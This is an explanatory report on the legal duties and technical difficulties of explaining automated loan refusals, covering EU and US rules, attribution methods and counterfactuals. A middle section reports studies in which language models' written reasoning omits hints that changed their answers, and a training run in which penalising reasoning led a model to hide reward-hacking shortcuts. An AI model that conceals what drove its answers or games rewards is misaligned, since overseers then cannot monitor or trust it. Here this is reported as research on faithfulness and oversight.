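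The judgment is clearer about what makes an explanation understandable than about how anyone can verify it. The expert's list was designed for verification, but much of it would have been useless to an ordinary customer. She could understand the Court's concise explanation, but she could not tell from it whether it was true. She can check her own data, but she depends on an authority or court being willing to check the rest. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice does not settle the dispute itself, so the Vienna court still had to decide what the agency must do. By then, more than five years had passed since the first finding against the agency.

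### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the work of explaining between the provider and the deployer. Article 13 gives the provider of a high-risk system a general duty of transparency towards deployers and requires it to supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This qualifier weakens the requirement, since a provider whose system has no such ability may have little to describe.

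Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law does not already provide it.

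If the lender's fully automated process refuses a loan, the GDPR right would therefore normally apply first. Article 86 matters more if a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at the score. The decision might then fall outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions, but it would still be based on the system's output.

The July 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute has published in full, postponed Article 13 but did not change its text. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also postponed, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements but covers only high-risk systems.

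### Adverse-action notices in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

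The official commentary on Regulation B is more detailed. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate to factors the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason even if the connection with creditworthiness is hard to see. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. To choose the reasons, the lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, as in the table above. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" can be enough.

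If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the credit bureau, explain the applicant's right to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors, and disclose any credit score it used and the main factors behind that score.

In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the CFPB said that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying its model is complex. The agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the status of any particular circular matters little to lenders because circulars interpret the law without adding to it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The July 2026 changes to Regulation B did not concern these notices.

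The US rules reach more people than the GDPR because lenders must contact every refused applicant, even those who don't ask how the decision was made. But the US rules require less of lenders, who can comply without telling applicants that a model was involved.

### Colorado's duty from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, Colorado's new law requires a deployer to give the person affected by an adverse decision a plain-language description of it, and of the automated system's role in it, within 30 days. The Senate's 6 May version of *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which the House later amended, also requires instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The notice must explain the person's rights to correct factual errors and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

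An adverse outcome can be a refusal or, in some cases, materially worse terms, such as a much higher interest rate. Colorado's law also covers more systems than California's rules, which start on the same day but apply only if a business makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law applies if the system's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

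The Senate's text requires a description of the system's role but does not explicitly require reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would require a notice to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a risk score was one of those reasons, the deployer would have to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. A deployer that could not accurately explain why the system influenced the decision would not comply with the draft rules.

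An exception is meant to prevent duplicate notices. In the draft's example, a lender that refuses a personal loan and sends the notice required by federal law does not need to send a second one if the federal notice also explains how to get more information and how to use the Colorado rights. On this reading, the lender might not have to describe the model's role. The Senate's text is stricter because it requires the federal notice to meet the state's disclosure requirements too, so a cautious lender would include a sentence describing the model's role.

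The department revised the draft on 6 October, and the office must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to several parts of the revision on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, including a presumption that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and reached a consistent result. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a loan officer might have refused the applicant anyway. That is true of some cases, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, which it is much better placed to produce than the applicant.

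Crenshaw also opposes requirements to name every source of personal data, including sources further up the supply chain, and to disclose scores on request. Naming every source could be very hard for a lender that buys data from brokers. The objection to disclosing scores is that people could use them to work out how the model operates. A single applicant learns little from a score of 12%, but someone who collected thousands of scores could learn much more. The Court of Justice also treated a credit profile as something the person has a right to see.

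Colorado gives deployers more control over trade secrets than the EU does. Under Colorado law, a deployer can withhold a trade secret if it tells the person it has done so, and it does not have to show the secret to an authority first.

Applicants cannot sue under the Colorado law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must generally give a deployer 60 days to correct a fixable violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The Department of Law said in a statement quoted by Crenshaw that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay enforcement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the court order pausing enforcement of the 2024 law also covers its replacement, until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's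 expected request for an injunction.

The lender's letter-drafting tool probably falls outside the Colorado law, because the Senate's text excludes routine communication of decisions. The lender is still responsible for what the letters contain.

| Law | Who explains to whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, to the person affected | The procedure and principles it actually applied to their data | Normally within a month of a request |
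| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | How to interpret and use the system's output | With the system, from December 2027 for credit models |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request |
| Regulation B | Lender to applicant | Specific principal reasons, or the right to request them | Within 30 days of a completed application |
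| Colorado law | Deployer to the person affected | The decision, the system's role, how to learn more and the person's rights | Within 30 days of the decision, from January 2027 |

### Three notices for one applicant

The lender could write to the applicant with one missed payment, debts of 8,000 and an income of 30,000 in several ways. Notice A is short and easy to read:

> We have refused your application for a personal loan. The principal reason is that your income is too low.

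Notice B gives the whole calculation:

> Your probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^2.0) = 11.9%, where 2.0 = 3.2 − (0.7 × 1) − (0.1 × 8) + (0.01 × 30). Our cut-off is 10%.

Notice C describes the decision in words:

> An automated system refused your application for a personal loan. No employee reviewed the decision. The system used your payment history, debts and income to estimate a 12% chance that you would default within a year, and we refuse applications above 10%. The main reason was a missed payment in the past year, which appears on your credit report. Without it, the estimate would have been about 6% and we would have approved the loan. You can use the link below to see the data we used and where it came from, get details of the system, correct a mistake or ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

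| Law | Notice A (income) | Notice B (formula) | Notice C (description) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Fails: does not describe what the lender actually did | Probably fails: few applicants could follow it | Probably passes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Fails: omits the system's role and gives the wrong reason | Probably fails: not a clear explanation | Probably passes |
| Regulation B | Fails: income was not a principal reason | Probably fails: does not identify the principal reasons | Passes on reasons |
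| Colorado law and August draft | Fails: inaccurate, with no account of the system or the person's rights | Fails: not in plain language | Probably passes if the linked page is complete |

Notice C would still need additions in the US, including the credit bureau's name and the applicant's right to a free copy of the report. Under Colorado's August draft, the lender would also have to send the notice in two ways, such as by email and post, if it had both addresses.

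Notice B is the most complete of the three, and a validator could use it to reproduce the score exactly. But the applicant would have to work out from the weights that the missed payment made the difference. If the lender used 500 decision trees, the equivalent notice would be many pages long.

Notice A is the most dangerous because it looks acceptable. It is specific and in plain language, and the applicant cannot tell that it is wrong. They might spend a year trying to earn more when they could have disputed a missed payment that the credit bureau had recorded by mistake. To catch the error, someone with access to the model would have to check the notice's faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. This check is easy with three inputs and a known formula, but much harder with a complex model.

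## Why complex models are hard to explain accurately

If the lender replaces its logistic regression with a model made of 500 decision trees, it can no longer read the effect of an input from a single weight. It has to work out the reasons for a decision after the model has made it.

Credit risk lenders now follow a close to standard practice of choosing the model that predicts best and then explaining it with a method such as SHAP or LIME, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026). Both methods produce feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the model's output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which SHAP and general measures of feature importance were the methods UK financial institutions used most.

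### Shapley values

SHAP calculates Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. In a credit model, SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the model's inputs.

Suppose the reference is an applicant with an average income and a long credit history, whose predicted risk of default is 5%. A low income alone adds 10 percentage points, and so does a thin credit file, meaning a short record of past borrowing. The two together add 40 points, so an applicant with both has a score of 45%. SHAP divides the 40 points in three steps:

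1. Start with the reference applicant, change the income to the refused applicant's, then change the credit file. The income adds 10 points and the file adds the other 30.
2. Make the same changes in the opposite order. Now the file adds 10 points and the income adds 30.
3. Average each input's contribution over the two orders. Income gets 20 points and the file gets 20.

With n inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

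φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S is any set of inputs that does not include *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The score v(S) is what the model predicts when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input *i*. A model with 30 inputs has more than 500 million such sets for each input, so software either samples the orders at random or uses shortcuts that work only for certain models, such as decision trees.

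Shapley values are popular partly because the shares always add up to the total and an input that never affects the score gets a share of zero. But in this example, 20 of the 40 points arise only when a low income and a thin file occur together, and splitting those points equally between the two is a convention. If a letter told the applicant that low income had added 20 points to a score of 45%, they would reasonably expect an average income to lower the score to 25%. It would actually fall to 15%, because removing either problem lowers the score by 30 points.

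### Local surrogate models

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for applications similar to the one in question:

1. Software makes many altered copies of the application.
2. The complex model scores each copy.
3. The software gives each copy a weight, which is higher if the copy closely resembles the original.
4. It fits a simple model to those scores, usually a linear one with only a few inputs.
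5. The simple model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

If f(z) is the complex model's score for copy *z*, g(z) is the simple model's score and π(z) is the copy's weight, the software chooses g to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

In the example there are only four possible applications, with scores of 45%, 15%, 15% and 5%. If each changed input cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the best linear fit attributes 26 points to income and 26 to the thin file. With equal weights, it would attribute 20 to each, the same as the Shapley values. If the weights fell very steeply, it would attribute nearly 30 to each. The credit model doesn't determine the right weights, so the explanation depends on a setting the analyst chooses.

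The simple model is also accurate only for applicants similar to the refused one. With the quarter weights, it gives the refused applicant a risk of 44%, which is nearly right, but it gives an applicant with neither problem a risk of −8%.

### Interactions and the choice of reference

The lender could also choose a different reference. If it compared the refused applicant with someone who had an average income but already had a thin file, the score to start from would be 15%. Income would get the whole difference of 30 points and the file would get none. All of the following figures are correct calculations for the same applicant and the same model:

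| Method | Low income | Thin file | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each problem alone to a reference applicant with neither | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Remove each problem alone from the refused applicant | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Shapley values, reference with neither problem | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| LIME, with weights that fall to a quarter | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| Shapley values, reference with a thin file | 30 | 0 | 30 |

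The choice of reference matters most to the applicant because it can remove a reason from the letter altogether. A lender whose typical customer is a student might reasonably use a thin file as its reference. The lender would never cite a short credit history in its letters, even to applicants whose scores would fall by 30 points with a longer one.

Checks for faithfulness can conflict in the same way. One check is whether the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. The Shapley values pass, but the effects of removing each problem add up to 60 instead of 40. Another check is whether correcting an input lowers the score by the stated share, which the removal effects pass and the Shapley values fail. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers this kind of conflict in relation to US refusal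 notices. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. This requires faithful explanations, since a lender could otherwise give a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. But a duty to be faithful does not by itself determine which of the five rows the lender should use.

### Correlated inputs

Software can leave an input out of the calculation only by putting something in its place. The two common ways to do this give different results when inputs are correlated.

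Suppose one applicant in ten has a low income, and these are exactly the people who work part-time. The model scores low-income applicants at 25% and everyone else at 5%, and it ignores working hours. The average score is 7%, so a part-time worker on a low income scores 18 points above average.

- If the software fills in missing inputs at random from the whole population, income gets 18 points and part-time work gets none.
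- If it fills them in from people who resemble the applicant, knowing that someone works part-time already reveals a low income. The two inputs then get 9 points each.

The random method correctly shows that the model does not use working hours, but it creates people who do not exist, such as part-time workers with high incomes. A complex model's scores for such people may be close to arbitrary because its training data contained nobody like them. The explanation depends partly on those scores.

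The other method uses only realistic applicants, but it can assign a share to an input the model does not use. This can help in a search for proxies, because it shows which characteristics are associated with high scores. It would be wrong in a refusal letter, which must give factors the model scored.

### Disagreement and instability

Because these differences come from what the methods measure, they also appear on real data. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) combined interviews with data scientists and tests on real datasets. Leading explanation methods often disagreed across several kinds of model and data, and 84% of those interviewed had encountered such disagreement in their daily work. The interviewees had no principled way to resolve it. The 84% figure does not measure how often two methods would give a loan applicant different reasons.

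*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This could help if it made the models simpler, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful to the model. In the lender's example, Shapley values and an equally weighted LIME both attribute 20 points to income, although correcting the income would lower the score by 30.

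Explanations can also change a great deal after a small change to the input. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this limitation alongside inaccuracy and the lack of any accepted measure of correctness. Some of this change is legitimate, since a model that changes abruptly at a certain income should have explanations that change there too, but the rest is noise. If the lender estimated the two Shapley values from 100 random orders, each would have a standard error of one point. One run might give income 21 points and the thin file 19, and the next might give the reverse, so the order of the reasons in the letter would be due to chance. Using the same random orders each time would make the letter repeatable but no more accurate.

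People can also deliberately make explanations that are plausible but misleading, so a convincing explanation from a supplier is not evidence that its model works as described.

### An impossibility result

A better attribution method may not solve these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately complex models, including neural networks, methods that are complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. These methods include SHAP. Complete means that the shares add up to the total, and linear means that the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

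Three possible models show how this can happen. Each adds 40 points for an applicant with a low income and a thin file:

| | Low income alone adds | Thin file alone adds | Both add | Shapley values | Fall in score if income were average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 and 20 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 and 20 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 and 20 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three models, so an applicant who knew only those values could not tell whether a higher income would help a lot or not at all. In the third model, either problem alone produces the full increase, so correcting only one changes nothing.

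Many real models are close to the second row for most applicants, and there the attributions are a fair guide. But the theorem means that a lender cannot rely on them without checking. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, once someone has defined exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. To learn how an average income would change this applicant's result, the lender can set the income to the average and run the model once.

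### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a perfectly faithful explanation depends on which model the lender happened to choose. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Of the 100 who had missed both a phone bill and a card payment, 30 defaulted. Of the 20 who had missed only a phone bill, 2 defaulted, as did 2 of the 20 who had missed only a card payment. Of the 860 who had missed neither, 43 defaulted.

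A model that uses only phone bills would assign a risk of 27% to the 120 people who had missed one and 5% to everyone else. A model that uses only card payments would assign the same two risks to groups of the same size. No measure of accuracy on this data could distinguish the two models. But an applicant who had missed both a phone bill and a card payment would receive a different reason from each model, and both reasons would be true. For the 40 people who had missed only one of the two, the decision itself would depend on which model was used.

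Different models can make similarly accurate predictions while relying on different information. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, Yang and colleagues trained sepsis networks with and without diagnosis codes. When they mixed patients from all years together, both kinds of network performed almost equally well, but an explanation could cite a diagnosis code only if the network used those codes.

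A faithful explanation of a model's decision doesn't show that the decision was the only reasonable one. A loan applicant may care more about whether another equally good model would have approved the loan, and no attribution method addresses that.

### Letters that a language model writes

Loan officers and applicants are unlikely to read a list of attributions, so some researchers propose having a language model turn it into prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that a fluent letter with no basis in the attributions can be more persuasive than a correct one. Common precautions are to give the model only the few most important factors, to forbid it to invent numbers, and to have it always choose the most probable next word.

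The first precaution seems essential. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) tested whether language models' explanations matched those derived from the credit model itself. Agreement was generally low unless the researchers supplied the ranking of factors. The lender's letter-drafting tool can therefore pass on reasons it is given but cannot be trusted to identify them itself. If the attributions it receives are misleading, a well-written letter will hide the problem.

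*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly distinguishes producing a plausible rationale from identifying what drove a decision. Language models are good at producing rationales, and people sometimes rate their explanations above those written by crowdworkers. These ratings measure plausibility, so a high rating is not evidence that an explanation identifies what drove the decision.

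### Do language models state their real reasons?

The problem would be different if the lender used a language model to decide on applications. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, so the lender might hope to read the reasons for a decision there.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually use hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they infer that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 test of this kind by Chen and others, the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

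*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the method to 12 models with public parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs across all models. In 10,276 cases the answer changed to the one in the hint, and the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

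The reasoning mentioned the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a leaked answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. This suggests that the reasoning is more likely to mention an influence that looks improper than one that looks ordinary. That is a problem for lenders, because the influences that worry them most, such as an applicant's postcode, look ordinary.

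Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the answer did so in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the models were instructed to select exactly one option, so a short answer would naturally leave the reasons out. Either way, a loan officer who saw only the answer would miss most of what the reasoning contained.

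These percentages depend on how the test is designed and scored. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models on one measure, with 98.9%, and seventh on another, with 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% in Young's main test is nearly twice the 39% from the year before, at least partly because Young's hints were more explicit and the scoring was broader.

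This method could understate or overstate how often a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. Some answers would have changed between runs without any hint, and in those cases the reasoning was right not to mention the hint. The hints in Young's test also all pointed to wrong answers, which may overstate how often reasoning mentions the influences on ordinary, correct answers. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

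Other evidence suggests that stated reasons are informative on average. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer generally helps other models predict its behaviour, although some combinations of model and dataset showed no measurable benefit, and some explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The features most associated with unfaithful explanations were mostly not protected characteristics, which is some reassurance about hidden social bias. But explanations that are informative on average are not enough for a lender, which needs the reason for each refusal to be correct.

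Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint, and they did so as well as a language model that read the whole reasoning afterwards. The written reasoning is therefore not the only place to look for an explanation, and may not be the best one. The result does not prove that the model had already settled on its answer, since a prediction can succeed without a fixed decision.

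### Penalties on written reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

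In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. This was one small run outside any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards instead of designing it as an experiment. Even so, it shows why a lender should be careful about correcting what a model writes. If the lender penalised every mention of postcodes in the reasoning, the model might stop mentioning them but continue to use them. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise the content of its models' reasoning.

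### How far researchers are from a full account

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. A complete account would let someone check any stated reason for an output against the actual calculation. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes this research, says that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally.

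In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing main goal of fully understanding these mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. This work is urgent partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

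*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier, from what it calls ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. The change of direction by two leading teams is good evidence that a full account of these models is not close, but weaker evidence that one is impossible. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a full account may be impossible, because any explanation of a terabyte-sized model that is short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything. This is a strong argument against a complete, readable explanation, but a refused applicant needs only the part that concerns one decision.

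Partial methods have made more progress. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe attribution graphs, which Anthropic used to trace some of the steps between a prompt and an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses such tools to help monitor its deployed models, although they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Each translation is itself an explanation, so someone has to check that it is faithful. A lender that rents a model through the internet normally has no access to its internal activity, so it would need the provider's help to use these tools.

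### Simpler models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining complex models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read. An explanation that sometimes disagrees with a complex model is sometimes wrong, and if it always agreed, nobody would need the original model. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a logistic regression with a few inputs, lets a lender avoid this problem because the calculation itself is the explanation.

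The main objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. How much less is disputed, even for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan records). *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* says that the best tree-based models outperform logistic regression on credit benchmarks by a margin institutions are unwilling to give up. Rudin argues that the difference is often small when the inputs are meaningful and well prepared. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute also doubt that complex models are always more accurate.

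Both sides can be right, because a small difference in accuracy can mean a large difference in money. With the invented figures for groups A and B, the lender refuses 780 of the 1,300 applicants who would default and expects a profit of 324,000 a month. Suppose a simpler model refused 20 fewer of those 1,300 and 20 more creditworthy applicants. Only 40 of 10,000 decisions would be worse, but the lender's profit would fall by 20 × 900 + 20 × 100 = 20,000 a month, or about 6%. Whether that is too much to pay for accurate explanations depends on whose interests count, since the lender bears most of the cost and the applicants get most of the benefit.

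Developers can often reduce the accuracy lost by using a simpler model. A plain logistic regression that matched the scores of 5%, 15% and 15% in the earlier example would predict 37% for an applicant with both problems, instead of 45%. The lender would refuse the applicant in either case. Adding one weight for the combination of a low income and a thin file would let the regression match all four scores, and people could still read it. This works only if the developers find the important combinations, and each addition makes the model harder to follow. Research cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggests that people can understand only about seven rules at once.

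A lender can find out whether a complex model outperforms a simpler one on its own loans by building both and comparing them on loans made after the training data ends. The European Banking Authority suggested in 2023 that banks avoid unnecessary complexity, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that supervisors could require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. Developers should have to provide this evidence because only they can run the comparison.

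Some difficulties remain with simple models. The lender still has to choose whom to compare an applicant with, and two equally accurate simple models can give different reasons, as the models based on phone bills and card payments did. No short, readable model can write free text either, but the lender may not need one for refusal letters, because a template with a fixed sentence for each reason would be enough.

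### Counterfactual explanations

A lender that keeps its complex model can offer counterfactual explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues specify that such an explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. The lender finds this change by running the model on altered applications, so the explanation is true of that model whatever its internal structure. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test.

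In the worked example, an average income alone would reduce the score from 45% to 15%, which is still above the cut-off of 10%. A longer credit history alone would have the same effect. Both together would reduce the score to 5%. The applicant learns that neither change is enough on its own, which they could not tell from the Shapley values of 20 and 20.

There are four main objections:

- Finding the "smallest" change requires a common scale. Somebody has to decide whether 5,000 of extra income is a larger change than another year of credit history.
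- The change may not be possible. An applicant cannot become older or acquire a longer credit history next week.
- Real changes affect several inputs. A new job might bring a higher income but also a shorter time with the current employer, which could raise the score again.
- The statement applies to the present model. If the lender retrains it, an applicant who does exactly what the letter suggested may still be refused.

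The lender can deal with the first two by offering several counterfactuals and limiting them to changes applicants can make. It can reduce the third by changing related inputs together. For the last, it could promise to honour the stated conditions for a few months, although it would then accept some loans that are too risky under its newer model.

A counterfactual shows an applicant a way to get approved, but it does not establish what mattered most in the refusal, and US lenders must give the principal reasons in their notices. Using attribution and counterfactuals together is better than using either alone. The lender could select a reason by attribution, then check it by correcting that input and running the model again. If the score hardly moved, as in the third model in the table above, the lender would know to examine combinations of inputs before sending the letter.

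### Limited explainability with safeguards

In a Financial Stability Institute paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors openly accept a trade-off between explainability and performance. Financial institutions would set explainability standards for each use, with stricter ones for decisions that affect customers or involve large sums. A supervisor could then allow a model that falls only slightly short of the standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones.

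In return, the bank would accept safeguards. These could include continuous monitoring, stronger control of data, human oversight and frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether outputs are stable and repeatable. Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop the model in extreme situations. For high-impact uses, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if it found a flaw. Where banks use complex models to calculate the capital they must hold, supervisors could limit the models to certain kinds of risk or set a stricter minimum for the result.

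The proposal's best argument is that banning complex models would also do harm. If a complex model predicts default better, banning it means lenders approve more people who cannot repay and reject more people who could. Existing guidance is also awkward for these models. It requires stricter checks for riskier models and often counts complexity as a risk, so explainability matters most for the models that are hardest to explain.

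Its weakest point is the condition that a model may fall only slightly short on explainability. As the paper notes, there is no accepted measure of it, so a supervisor would have no clear way to tell a small shortfall from a large one. The condition on performance is easier to apply, but in lending it takes at least a year to confirm that a model meets it on new loans.

The safeguards also protect the lender better than the applicant. Monitoring can show that the model's predictions are too low on average, and a circuit breaker can stop the model in a crisis, but neither accurately explains why a particular applicant was refused. Human oversight helps only if the reviewer has information besides the model's explanation. A loan officer who is wrongly told that low income was the main reason, and cannot check, is likely to repeat the error.

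Models bought from third parties are harder to explain accurately. In the 2024 UK survey, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because these came from third parties. Japan's supervisory guidance accepts that validation of such models may have to rely on the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it.

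Limited explainability is easiest to justify when no individual needs a reason for the model's output, such as when a bank forecasts how much cash its machines will need. It is much harder to justify for loan refusals, because the lender has a legal duty to give each applicant accurate reasons. Even if a supervisor relaxed its own standards for the lender's 500-tree model, that separate duty would still apply.

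## Whether the three risks are distinct and all need monitoring

The case for monitoring drift, bias and explainability separately has four premises:

1. Each risk can occur without the other two.
2. Each has its own evidence and its own remedy.
3. Each can arise or worsen after release.
4. Testing before release cannot rule that out.

If all four are true, an organisation that monitors only one of the risks can miss the others. Whether monitoring all three is worth the cost also depends on how much harm each could do. A bank, for instance, has little reason to monitor its forecasts of cash-machine demand for bias.

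### One case for each risk

Drift can occur without the other two problems. Suppose the lender uses a logistic regression with three inputs, and a downturn raises the default rate from 5% to 9% among borrowers in both group A and group B. The predicted default rates are now equally too low for both groups, and the refusal letters still correctly describe how the model reached each score.

Bias can also occur alone. Suppose the same model has refused 6.7% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 15% in group B every month since launch, the same rates as in its tests. Nothing has drifted, and anyone can read the formula.

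A model can lack explainability without drift or bias. Suppose the lender uses 500 decision trees whose predictions match the outcomes and whose approval and error rates are the same in both groups. The lender tells some applicants by letter that their income was too low, although a higher income would not have changed their scores.

The second premise needs more qualification, because the evidence and remedies overlap:

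| Risk | What the lender needs to detect it | What might correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Later outcomes, or changes in inputs and scores | Repairing a data feed, recalibrating or retraining |
| Bias | Applicants' groups and the decisions, plus outcomes for error rates | Removing an input, collecting better data or changing the cut-off |
| Lack of explainability | Access to the model, to rerun altered applications | Another explanation method or a simpler model |

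The lender has to wait for outcomes, which delays its detection of both drift and unequal error rates. But it can check its explanations on the first day, without knowing which group anyone belongs to or whether anyone has repaid.

### Causes, harms and performance by group

Drift is a cause, bias is a harm, and a lack of explainability is a missing ability, which does harm when, for example, an applicant receives the wrong reason for a decision. A risk register that lists all three side by side may therefore count the same wrongful refusal twice. A lender can avoid this by recording causes and harms in separate columns. It still has to measure both, because drift can lose money without creating a disparity, and some disparities exist even when the model has not drifted.

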